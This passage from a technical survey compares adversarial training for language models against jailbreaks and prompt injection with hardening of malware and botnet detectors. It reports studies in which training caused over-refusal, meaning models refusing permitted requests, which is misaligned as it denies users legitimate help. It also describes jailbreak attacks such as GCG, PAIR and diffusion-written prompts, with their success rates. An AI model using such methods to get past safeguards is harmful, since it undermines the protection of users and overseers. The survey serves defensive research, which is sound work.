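On Llama 3 8B, at least one of the five attacks still succeeded for 36% of requests, compared with 77% for MixAT, the next best. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 18% and 75%. These are lower bounds on the worst-case success rate, since another attack could succeed where these five failed.

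The method needs both the sampled prompts and the inner search over embedding changes. A Llama model trained on the sampled prompts alone resisted inpainting best of all, with attacks succeeding on 23% of requests, but Best-of-N succeeded on 88% and GCG on 20%. Training on embedding changes alone left the model vulnerable to inpainting instead, and in both cases some attack worked on 88% of requests. Combining the two removed most of the vulnerability to Best-of-N, with slightly less protection against inpainting than training on sampled prompts alone.

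Much of the improvement, though, is against inpainting, the kind of attack that supplied the training prompts. The test requests were different, but the model had already trained on prompts generated this way. The fall from 88% to 32% therefore shows that training against this attack works, but it is weaker evidence that robustness carries over to unfamiliar attacks. The comparison also leaves out translation and the past tense, the two examples that motivated the method.

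Hu and colleagues prove a bound that would justify training on sampled prompts. Suppose the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average total variation distance between the real prompts for a harmful reply and the diffusion model's prompts. (Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 1.) Then

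$$\big|R(\theta) - R_{\text{diff}}(\theta)\big| \le 2M\varepsilon,$$

where $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the same expected loss with the diffusion model's prompts in place of real ones.

The bound guarantees little unless $\varepsilon$ is small, and Hu and colleagues do not measure $\varepsilon$. Two averages of a loss between $-M$ and $M$ cannot differ by more than $2M$, so the bound is trivial at $\varepsilon = 1$. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes the distribution, so the theorem doesn't directly describe the training they ran. The theorem also concerns the average loss over natural prompts, while an attacker can pick the worst prompt.

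Two further experiments are better evidence that the prompts matter. When Hu and colleagues raised the number of effective training prompts per behavior from one to 16, the success rate of inpainting fell from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed around 0.4. When they trained instead on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 sampled prompts, inpainting succeeded on 61% of requests at equal compliance, more often than against the model trained on a single effective prompt per behavior. The malware experiments similarly suggested that which variants a detector trains on matters more than how many.

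DAT also increased over-refusal. XSTest compliance on Llama 3 8B fell from 0.660 to 0.464, although general knowledge scores barely changed. Training on embedding changes alone also lowered compliance to 0.464, so the sampled prompts did not add to over-refusal on that model. They may have done so on Qwen2.5-14B, where compliance fell from 0.748 to 0.544 with embedding changes alone and to 0.464 with DAT. Hu and colleagues also varied the training settings on Llama to trade robustness against compliance, and DAT resisted inpainting better than the other methods at similar levels of compliance.

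Training can also make better use of a fixed set of prompts by giving more weight to difficult examples. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) weights each adversarial example in proportion to $e^{L_i/\tau}$, where $L_i$ is its loss and a smaller $\tau$ puts more emphasis on the worst cases. If $\tau = 1$ and two examples have losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight. On Mistral 7B, this weighting reduced average attack success from 10.0% to about 5.7% for one form of embedding-space training, and from 44.1% to 20.6% for another.

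In Hu and colleagues' terms, reweighting can only shift weight among examples already in the training set, so a past-tense version of a prompt that isn't in the set keeps a weight of zero. Zhang and colleagues tested 40 harmful requests, asked directly and through human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They did not test inpainting, so it is unknown whether emphasizing hard examples would help against it.

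### Longer suffixes

Robustness carries over much better when the new attack is a longer version of the old one. Fu and colleagues argue that a model needs training only on suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt M$ to withstand suffixes of length $M$. If training on 10-token suffixes gives some protection against 25-token suffixes, training on 20-token suffixes should give about as much protection against 100-token suffixes, because $\sqrt{25}/10 = \sqrt{100}/20$.

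They derive this relation for a much simpler model than a chatbot. The model sees $N$ examples of a linear relationship, each an input with $d$ features and its correct output, and has to predict the output for a new input. The attacker appends $M$ more examples and shifts the input of each by a limited distance, to make the prediction as wrong as possible. If $M_{\text{train}}$ and $M_{\text{test}}$ are the numbers of shifted examples in training and testing, the expected error under attack is at most

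$$C\left[\,d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}\,\right],$$

where $C$ is a constant. The suffix lengths appear only in the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$, so the bound stays the same as long as that ratio does. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The model has a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step, and starts training from a particular form of initial parameters.
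- Training minimizes an upper bound on the adversarial loss, in infinitely small steps and for an unlimited time.
- Neither suffix length grows faster than $N$.
- The attacker can shift each input by a distance proportional to $\sqrt d$.

Keeping the ratio fixed stops the bound from growing but doesn't make it small, because of the factor $N^2$. $C$ is also unknown, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many tokens are enough for a real model.

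Fu and colleagues tested whether training on short adversarial suffixes protects chat models against longer ones. They trained five models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. For every model, the correlation between GCG's success rate and $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ was above 0.7, where $M_{\text{test}}$ and $M_{\text{train}}$ are the suffix lengths used in the attack and in training. Training on 20 tokens reduced GCG's success rate by at least 30% at every tested length and took about 12 to 14 hours, compared with 18 to 20 hours for 50 tokens.

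These correlations support the claim that training on short suffixes helps against long ones. They are weaker evidence for the square root, since the success rate would probably also correlate with $M_{\text{test}}/M_{\text{train}}$ or another ratio that rises with the test length and falls with the training length.

The relation was less regular for other suffix attacks. On Llama 3 8B, the correlation was 0.26 for BEAST, which builds a suffix one token at a time, and zero for GCQ. In most cases with AmpleGCG and a second method called AutoDAN, the trained models resisted almost every attack, so there was little variation to explain.

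### Attacks that leave the suffix alone

Fu and colleagues also tried two attacks that add no optimized suffix. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, stopped working entirely on both models they tested once the training suffixes had 20 tokens. PAIR behaved differently, as these success rates show, in percent:

| Training suffix | None | 5 tokens | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
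| Vicuna-7B | 84 | 53 | 48 | 42 | 50 | 44 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71 | 20 | 17 | 25 | 19 | 24 | 26 |

Training on suffixes as short as five tokens helped against PAIR, probably because it taught the models to refuse harmful requests more often in general. Training on longer suffixes did not consistently help more. More training on one kind of edit can therefore keep improving robustness to that kind without improving robustness to another.

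Adversarial training can fail when the same kind of edit is moved to a different position. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned language models into classifiers, trained them on GCG suffixes, and then tested them with the adversarial tokens elsewhere in the text. When the tokens came 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model was reliably robust, though the researchers ran this last test only once per model because it takes much more computation. Only the position of the tokens had changed, so the attacks at the start lay outside the allowed set used in training.

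### Models that score texts

Testing a chatbot's robustness requires a judge to decide whether its answers are harmful, and the chatbot can look robust by refusing everything. Models that score texts avoid both problems. Tamber and colleagues studied three kinds: retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which rank those passages; and reward models, which rate a chatbot's replies. An attack on a reranker succeeds if an irrelevant passage moves to first place, or if inserting an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage raises the passage's score.

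The table shows results for rerankers. For attacks that swap words or tokens, it gives the average number of edits needed, counting a failed attack as 512 edits. For attacks that insert sentences, it gives the success rate.

| Training | HotFlip swaps (edits) | Swaps that fit the context (edits) | Inserted sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 62 | 88 | 21.1 |
| HotFlip | 178 | 111 | 21.8 |
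| Embedding perturbations | 76 | 91 | 20.1 |
| Inserted text | 52 | 83 | 0.2 |
| Combined | 151 | 116 | 0.3 |

Training on HotFlip's gradient-guided swaps nearly tripled the number of HotFlip edits an attacker needed, but did nothing against inserted sentences. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated that attack but made HotFlip attacks slightly easier. Training on embedding perturbations, which had carried over to GCG in chat models, gave little protection here. That training used only one gradient step per example, so a longer search might have worked better.

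The combined training used HotFlip, embedding perturbations, inserted text and simple changes such as deleted letters or repeated words. It protected well against these attacks, but much less against swaps that fit the context, which come from a separate language model and were not part of the training. Against these swaps, the combined method raised the number of edits from 88 to 116 but reduced the attack success rate only from 93.8% to 92.4%.

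Carry-over also depended on what the model was for. In reward models, training on inserted text raised the number of HotFlip edits from 94 to 142, more than embedding perturbations did, but the same training had the opposite effect in rerankers. A finding that training on one attack protects against another may therefore hold for only one type of model.

The combined training made the models more robust without an obvious loss of quality. It raised the rerankers' average score on ordinary search tasks from 61.5 to 62.4, and the reward models' score fell only from 63.3 to 62.9. Scoring models cannot refuse requests, which may partly explain why the loss of quality was smaller than in chat models.

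### Does a larger model help?

Size alone has not made language models reliably robust. Mazeika and colleagues found no correlation between size and robustness within families of chat models. Against Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, GCG succeeded on 32.5%, 30.0% and 37.5% of requests, respectively. Howe and colleagues found that the effect of size depended on the task. Among models without adversarial training, GCG fooled the smallest movie-review classifier (7.6 million parameters) almost every time and the largest (about 12 billion) less than 20% of the time. For spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

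During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more total computation, because they used more on each example. Their advantage on unseen attacks depended on the attack. Training on GCG carried over to BEAST, a weaker attack, about equally well at every size. Larger models did better when the adversarial tokens moved to a point near the end of the input. But when Howe and colleagues trained on random tokens and tested with GCG, small models benefited more than larger ones, with GCG's success rate against them falling from above 95% to below 75%. As in the malware experiments, training on a weak attack gave poor protection against a strong one.

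Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needed to fool a spam classifier 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. Plotted against training computation on logarithmic scales, attack computation had a slope below 1 for every model size, so an attacker could offset a doubling of the defender's computation by less than doubling their own.

Larger models gave the defender a better starting point, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacks could eventually require more compute than defense if that trend continues. They extrapolate from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters facing the attack used in training. The slopes were even less favorable to the defender when the attack or its position in the text was new to the model.

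## Can an easier attack replace the real one during training?

Finding attacks takes much of the computation in adversarial training, so researchers in both fields have tried training on substitutes that are quicker to find. A gradient search can alter a malware detector's features, or a language model's embeddings, without producing a file or a prompt. An attacker could not submit most of the inputs it finds.

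Let $S(x)$ again be the set of inputs that an attacker could really submit, and let $T(x)$ be the set that the cheaper search explores. If $T(x)$ contains all of $S(x)$, then

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \;\le\; \max_{x'\in T(x)} L(\theta, x', y),$$

so a model that withstands everything in $T(x)$ also withstands every real attack. If some real attacks lie outside $T(x)$, the inequality can fail, and the substitute helps only if the model happens to treat the two kinds of input alike. Making $T(x)$ very large has a cost too, because the model then has to give the right answer on many inputs that will never occur, which can lower its accuracy on the ones that do.

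### From a feature vector back to a file

A malware detector computes its features from a file, and in general nobody can reverse that computation. Many feature vectors don't correspond to any file. This is a small problem when the features are only import flags, because an attacker can usually set a flag by adding an unused import. But many detectors also use counts, sizes and byte frequencies, which depend on one another. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) studied a detector that records both which functions a file imports and how many it imports in total. A gradient search can switch on fifty import flags and leave the total at ten, a combination no file can have.

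Adding one import to a real file also changes that import's flag, the total number of imports and the byte frequencies, so an attack on files changes features that a gradient search might have left unchanged. Such an attack has to make the edit, run the program in isolation to check that it still works, extract the features again and query the detector. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that AIMED, an attack of this kind, took an average of 45.3 seconds per example, while PGD, the gradient search on the features, took 0.002 seconds. At those rates, 1,500 examples would take about 19 hours with AIMED and three seconds with PGD.

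### From an embedding back to text

Almost none of the vectors in a language model's embedding space correspond to tokens. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a search may move each embedding by at most 0.1. From (1, 0) it can reach (0.95, 0.08), which isn't the embedding of any token, and rounding it to the nearest token returns the original. The only text in the search region is the unaltered prompt, even though the region contains infinitely many vectors.

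Searches on real models can have similar limits. Xhonneux and colleagues capped the change to each token's embedding at 5% to 10% of the average embedding length. Their search also changes only the tokens already in the prompt, whereas a suffix attack adds new ones. $T(x)$ therefore doesn't contain suffix attacks, and the inequality gives no reason to expect protection against them.

### Typing errors, botnets and malware

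Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on unrealistic inputs protects classifiers against realistic attacks, which produce inputs an attacker could plausibly use. The table gives the percentage of attacked inputs that each classifier still labeled correctly.

| Classifier | No attacks in training | Unrealistic attack in training | Realistic attack in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
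| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic (Rbot) | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic (Virut) | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

For text, the realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces important words with synonyms. The substitute was DeepWordBug, which adds typos to important words, such as "pKorly" for "poorly". An attacker could submit text with these typos, but a spell checker filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful attacks, compared with 7.3% of TextFooler's. Training on DeepWordBug achieved 12% to 31% of the improvement that training on TextFooler did. Against PWWS, a second synonym attack that neither kind of training had used, it achieved 36% to 56%. Training on DeepWordBug for 20 passes through the data instead of five did not close the gap.

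The second group of detectors had to recognize traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, using features such as the number of bytes sent. These features must follow rules, such as total bytes equaling the number of connections times the average bytes per connection. The realistic attack, FENCE, follows the rules, but PGD doesn't account for them, and none of its results satisfied the ones the researchers checked. Training on PGD still protected all three detectors completely, or on 99.7% of inputs according to the paper's discussion. It also reduced the detectors' performance on unaltered traffic less than FENCE training did.

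The inequality helps to explain this success. Both attacks had the same limit on the total size of a change, and FENCE searched a subset of the changes that PGD searched. However, PGD stopped at the first successful change instead of looking for the worst, so the guarantee did not strictly apply. The perfect scores also call for some caution, because FENCE follows gradients and was the only attack in the test. A detector whose gradients had become uninformative would also have scored well. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with, scoring 63.5 on a measure where guessing scores 50.

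The malware detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Training on 1,500 files from AIMED made it much more robust to AIMED. Training on 1,500 examples from any of three substitutes left accuracy under attack between 75% and 77%, and using 6,000 examples made no difference. One of these substitutes, a genetic search called MoEvA2, failed even though it followed every rule the researchers had written for the features. PGD had worked on botnet traffic despite breaking the rules, so following them didn't determine whether a substitute worked.

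### Direction, distance and features

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing the directions in which the attacks move an input. If one attack moves it by a vector $a$ and another by $b$, the cosine similarity $a \cdot b / (\lVert a\rVert \lVert b\rVert)$ is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The average similarity between the unrealistic and realistic attacks was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnet traffic, about 0.9 for text and 0.39 for malware.

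They also measured distance, with a quantity they call aggressiveness:

$$\text{aggressiveness} = \frac{D(x, \hat x)}{D(x, x^{nn})}.$$

Here $\hat x$ is the altered input, and $x^{nn}$ is the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wants to imitate. For malware, AIMED averaged 42, and the substitutes averaged at most 0.02.

The features each attack changed followed the same pattern. On the Neris botnet data, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the number of bytes sent from port 443. On malware, MoEvA2 changed only byte frequencies, while AIMED also changed many features that describe imports. The text attacks moved inputs in similar directions and by similar distances, but the typing errors clustered in a few regions of the model's internal space and the synonyms spread more widely, which would explain why typing errors gave only partial protection.

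Direction and shared features fit the results better than distance does. On two of the botnet datasets, FENCE moved inputs about four times as far as PGD did, yet the protection was still complete. A few extreme files may also account for AIMED's average of 42, since the paper lists a standard deviation of 629 that appears to belong to that average.

The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to realism. The botnet detectors trained on new attacks throughout, while the malware detector trained on a fixed set. Because a random forest has no gradient, the researchers ran PGD on a separate neural network, so some of the resulting examples may never have fooled the detector that trained on them.

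### Changing pixels or changing programs

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* allows a cleaner comparison because it uses both kinds of attack on the same neural network. The detector turns each Windows file into an image, classifies the image, and adapts every month to new malware. PGD changes every pixel slightly, even if no program corresponds to the resulting image. MalGuise alters the program itself while preserving what it does. The table gives average attack success rates and the share of unaltered malware that each detector caught, in percent. A limit of 2/255 means that each pixel can change by at most two steps on a scale of 256 brightness levels.

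| Attacks in training | PGD, limit 2/255 | PGD, limit 8/255 | MalGuise | Unaltered malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| PGD, limit 2/255 | 3.2 | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| MalGuise, recent malware only | 100 | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| MalGuise, older and recent malware | 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

Training the detector against either PGD or MalGuise did not make it robust to the other. Across six versions of PGD training, MalGuise succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time, about as often as against the undefended detector. Each attack can make changes that the other can't, because PGD can alter every pixel, while an edited piece of code probably changes some pixels by far more than PGD's limit of 8/255.

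PGD training did not protect even against larger PGD changes unless it included them. Training with the 8/255 limit reduced the larger attack's success rate to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

The evidence on MalGuise is weaker than that on PGD, because MalGuise rarely succeeded and its success varied a lot from month to month. The researchers also attacked only malware that all nine of their detectors had caught, which leaves out the files that were easiest to disguise. They suggest that the image network, which was first trained on ordinary photographs, is not very sensitive to small local changes. Against an older detector that reads raw bytes, the same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

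The substitute also saved no time. A monthly update took 0.90 hours with PGD training at the smaller limit and 0.76 hours with MalGuise training on recent malware, including the time for the attacks. The real attack took so little time because each update used only 500 recent files, some of them benign, and 30 attacks ran in parallel. Attacking the older malware as well raised the total to 18.4 hours and more than halved the share of unaltered malware that the detector caught.

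### Continuous adversarial training

For jailbreaks, the substitute has worked better than the gap between embeddings and text would suggest. The method that Xhonneux and colleagues introduced is called continuous adversarial training (CAT). Let $e(x)$ be the embeddings of a harmful request $x$, $t$ a compliant reply and $r$ a refusal. The search takes 10 gradient steps toward the change that makes the compliant reply most likely:

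$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert \le \epsilon} \log p_\theta(t \mid e(x)+\delta),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to token $i$. The model then trains on

$$\min_\theta\; -\mathbb E_{(x,t,r)}\Big[\log p_\theta(r \mid e(x)+\delta^*) - \log p_\theta(t \mid e(x)+\delta^*)\Big] - \mathbb E_{(u,v)}\Big[\log p_\theta(v \mid u)\Big].$$

As in R2D2, the loss favors the refusal over the compliant reply and preserves good answers $v$ to ordinary questions $u$. The log-probability of the compliant reply, $\log p_\theta(t \mid \cdot)$, can fall without limit, so training could keep reducing it at the expense of everything else. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore almost switch off the refusal term and the compliant-reply term, each once it passes a cutoff.

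A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary questions. It compares the trained model with the original model $p_0$ through

$$h = \log\frac{p_\theta(r \mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(r \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(t \mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(t \mid x)}$$

and minimizes $(h - 1/2\beta)^2$. Once the refusal has gained a margin of $1/2\beta$ over the compliant reply, the loss gives no reason to push further, which helps to keep the model close to the original.

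Xhonneux and colleagues tested 40 harmful requests. On Mistral 7B, CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 87.5% to 17.5% and AutoDAN's from 65% to zero, but PAIR's only from 90% to 77.5%. On Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, PAIR's success rate was 40% both before and after CAT, and zero after CAPO.

The embedding changes seem to provide the protection. When the researchers trained a Gemma model with CAPO but left out these changes, it became no more robust. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their reported p-value of 0.0075 implies a sample of only four models, all versions of Gemma.

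Latent adversarial training applies the same idea deeper in the network, by searching for harmful changes to the numbers in a hidden layer. The altered numbers are even further from text, since they need not correspond to any embeddings, let alone any tokens. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, Stephen Casper and colleagues used an untargeted version, which pushes the model away from good outputs without aiming at a particular bad one. In some cases it helped remove hidden triggers that poisoned training data had planted in a model.

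### Adding some real text

*MixAT* trains on both embedding changes and discrete attacks, including paraphrased requests. The paper argues that training on either kind alone limits how well robustness carries over. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. On Zephyr 7B, average attack success was 85.6% without adversarial training, between 5.0% and 7.5% with CAT, and 1.25% with MixAT. On Llama 3 8B, it was 6.25% with CAT and about 3.1% with MixAT.

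The added text did not fully close the gap. Hu and colleagues tested prompts written by a diffusion model, and these still worked against MixAT on most requests.

### The price in ordinary use

Fu and Wang applied CAT to six chat models and measured their robustness and the quality of their answers to ordinary instructions. The win rate in this table is the percentage, corrected for answer length, of those instructions on which a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to an older reference model's. The other columns give attack success rates in percent.

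| Model | GCG, before → after CAT | PAIR, before → after | Win rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 64.4 → 7.8 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 56.0 → 12.2 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 24.2 → 13.4 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 41.8 → 5.0 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 46.2 → 15.2 | 91.1 → 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 21.0 → 4.4 | 64.0 → 41.8 |

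Training took 6 to 16 minutes per model and made both attacks less successful on all six models. But every model also gave worse answers, and Mistral's win rate fell by 75 points. Some of the apparent robustness may come from this damage, since a model that answers badly or refuses often is also hard to jailbreak.

### Why might embedding changes protect against tokens?

Fu and Wang offer a mathematical explanation with the same kind of simplified model as the earlier theory of suffix lengths. The model again predicts the output for a new input $x_q$ from $N$ examples of a linear relationship, $y_i = w \cdot x_i$, but it first multiplies each input by a matrix $W$, which represents the embedding matrix. During training, the attacker shifts each embedded example $Wx_i$ by a distance of up to $\epsilon$. During testing, the attacker shifts the last $M$ inputs themselves by up to $\rho$.

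There is a simple link between the two attacks. Let $\sigma_{\max}$ be the largest singular value of $W$, the most by which it stretches any vector. Shifting an input by $\rho$ then shifts its embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$. If $\sigma_{\max}\rho \le \epsilon$, training has already allowed for every shift that the test attacker can make, so $T(x)$ contains $S(x)$. The theorem by Fu and Wang doesn't require this condition. It bounds the expected error under attack by

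$$C_1\,\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4} + C_2,$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the trained $W$, $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. If the singular values stay fixed, a larger $\epsilon$ in training lowers the bound on error from input attacks.

The proof shares the suffix-length theory's assumptions of a single simplified attention layer and idealized training. Two more assumptions concern the embeddings and the attack:

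- The embeddings have no more dimensions than the inputs. Language models generally satisfy this if each token counts as a vector with one entry per word in the vocabulary.
- The test attacker can shift an input by a small distance in any direction. A token swap isn't like this. It moves a single 1 to another position, which is always a distance of $\sqrt 2$.

The last assumption matters most here, because the theorem relates one continuous attack to another. It says nothing directly about jumps between tokens.

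A one-dimensional case shows where the protection comes from. Suppose the inputs have variance 1, $N$ is large and $W$ is a single number $\sigma$. The formula that Fu and Wang derive for the trained model then becomes approximately

$$\hat y = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\epsilon^2}\Big(\frac1N\sum_i y_i x_i\Big)x_q .$$

Without an attack, the average in brackets is close to $w$, so with $\epsilon = 0$ the prediction is right. With $\sigma = \epsilon = 1$ the fraction is 1/2, so an attacker who shifts the inputs changes the prediction only half as much, but the prediction is also half as large as it should be. As $\epsilon$ grows, the model stops using its examples, and attacks on them have no effect. The constant $C_2$ in the bound allows for this loss of accuracy. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request is robust because its answer doesn't depend on the request.

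The fraction also depends only on the ratio of $\epsilon$ to $\sigma$. If training doubles $\sigma$, it cancels the effect of doubling $\epsilon$, so whether a larger $\epsilon$ helps depends on how training changes the embedding matrix.

The theorem favors singular values that are neither very large nor very small, and Fu and Wang tested this by training with CAT plus a penalty on the variance of those values. On Vicuna the win rate rose from 36.7% to 65.1%, but PAIR's success rate also rose, from 7.8% to 16.0%. On Llama-3.1 the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%, with little change in robustness to most attacks. Fu and Wang had also cut the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1. That change alone could make a model more useful and less robust. Varying the penalty's strength between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, so the experiment gives the theory little support.

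### A less successful test on prompt injection

Chen and colleagues trained models on embedding attacks as a defense against prompt injection. They added ten adjustable vectors to each planted instruction, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "of". A search then adjusted the vectors for five or ten steps to make the model more likely to follow the instruction. They tried each step count with the vectors in three positions, which gave six configurations on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the comparison model on planted instructions in fixed text templates, without a search.

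| Training | Search steps | Attack success (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | AlpacaEval2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1 | 46.5 | 23.7 |
| Fixed text | – | 1.8 | 46.7 | 24.0 |
| Vectors in random gaps | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 | 18.3 |
| Vectors in random gaps | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 | 17.2 |
| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 | 18.4 |
| Vectors between sentences | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 | 16.9 |
| Vectors at the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 | 19.6 |
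| Vectors at the end | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 | 17.0 |

(MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning, and AlpacaEval2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.)

All six configurations made the model far more robust, but none matched the fixed text. More search steps lowered attack success at every position but also lowered the MMLU-Pro score by up to 19 points.

The test attacks were fixed text, which gave an advantage to the model trained on similar templates. That model failed on 89.1% of examples under stronger attacks, in which the attacker could search for a new injection. Chen and colleagues report no such test for the six embedding configurations, so it is unknown which would do best against an attacker who adapts.

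### What separates the successes from the failures?

The overlap between the inputs PGD searches and those real attacks produce mostly explains the malware and botnet results. Training with PGD protected the botnet detectors when its search region contained the realistic attacks and both PGD and those attacks relied on the same feature. It failed on Windows malware when the real edits changed other features or went far beyond the limit used in training.

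Jailbreaks don't fit this pattern, because embedding training protects against suffixes that lie outside its search region. This is possibly because the harmful request stays in the prompt when an attacker adds a suffix, and the right response is always to refuse. Embedding training may teach the model to respond more firmly to the request itself, whatever surrounds it. That would also explain why it protects less reliably against PAIR and diffusion-written prompts, since those attacks change the request.

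The same explanation could account for the weaker results elsewhere. A planted instruction is often harmless in itself and wrong to follow only because it comes from untrusted data, so the model can't learn to refuse it everywhere. Tamber and colleagues found that embedding changes gave little protection to rerankers, which have no refusal response. No experiment here tests the explanation directly, for example by comparing the same embedding attack on tasks with and without a standard refusal.

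Whether a substitute is worth using also depends on how much computation the least demanding real attack takes. GCG suffixes are slow to find, so using embedding changes instead saves a great deal of computation. Fixed prompt injections take almost no computation, so a substitute would save little. In the monthly malware updates, the real attack took about as much computation as the substitute.

Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest trying a substitute attack on a small scale first, and conclude that if it brings no improvement there, a larger budget won't help. Their experiments support this only up to a fourfold increase in the number of examples. Even a small trial requires some real attacks to test against, and these may be worth training on too, since in their malware experiments 1,500 real files achieved what 6,000 artificial examples could not.

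## Must attacks be regenerated as the model learns?

Training on stored attacks saves computation, but the attacks can become outdated as the model learns. Let $\hat x_s$ be the edit that a search finds against the model's parameters $\theta_s$ at step $s$. If the model trains on this edit at a later step $t$, its loss falls short of the worst case by

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta_t,x',y)-L(\theta_t,\hat x_s,y)=\underbrace{\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(\theta_t,x',y)-L(\theta_t,\hat x_t,y)}_{\text{search error}}+\underbrace{L(\theta_t,\hat x_t,y)-L(\theta_t,\hat x_s,y)}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

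A new search removes the staleness but not the search error. Staleness can also be negative, which means the old edit has a higher loss than the one the new search finds. Suppose the worst possible edit has a loss of 4, a quick new search finds an edit with a loss of 1, and an old edit from a thorough search still has a loss of 2. The defender then does better to train on the old edit.

### Random and guided edits to raw bytes

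*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) trained detectors that read the bytes of a Windows program directly. The main detector, MalConv, takes up to two megabytes and maps each byte to an embedding of eight numbers, as a language model with a vocabulary of 256 tokens would. The paper used three attacks that keep the program working. Displacement moves pieces of code and fills the gaps with instructions that have no effect. Replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones. The third attack appends bytes to the end of the file.

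Each attack has a guided version, which uses the gradient of the detector's loss to choose changes, and a random version, which makes the same kinds of change without using the detector. Training on random displacement reduced the success rate of guided displacement attacks only from 90% to 78%, while training on guided displacement reduced it to 13%. For attacks that append bytes, training on the random version reduced the guided version's success rate from 84% to 79%, while training on the guided version reduced it to 30%. Training on random replacement left the success rate of replacement attacks at 26%.

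Guidance also added little running time. Guided displacement and appending took at most 20% longer than the random versions, and guided replacement took 132 seconds per file, compared with 478 for random replacement.

These results show the value of guiding attacks more than the value of regenerating them as the model learns. Random edits don't depend on the model, so they can't become outdated as it changes. Lucas and colleagues did not store guided attacks from an early model and train on them later, which would have tested directly whether attacks need to be regenerated.

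Even the new attacks were slightly out of date by the time the model trained on them. More than 140 workers on thirteen servers generated attacks in parallel, each starting from the latest parameters, and every training batch used four of the results. If all the workers were busy, the model went through about 35 updates in the time an average attack took. Training still worked with a delay of that size, in runs of up to 55,000 updates.

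### Weaker versions of the same attack

At the speed reported in earlier research, full-strength replacement attacks for one pass through the training data would have taken a single worker about 31 years. Lucas and colleagues therefore trained on weaker versions. They limited displacement and replacement to between one and ten passes through each program, then tested the detectors against attacks of up to 200 passes. These are the results for displacement:

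| Passes per attack in training | Seconds per attack | Success of 200-pass attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | – | 90 |
| 1 | 28 | 30 |
| 3 | 45 | 16 |
| 5 | 63 | 13 |
| 10 | 101 | 9 |

Training on displacement attacks cut to a single pass gave most of the protection, but in the SLEIPNIR experiments, training on the weak BCA search gave almost no protection against stronger searches. One likely reason is that BCA fooled the undefended detector less than half the time, whereas most displacement attacks on an undefended detector succeed within the first pass. A shortened attack may be enough for training as long as it still fools the model.

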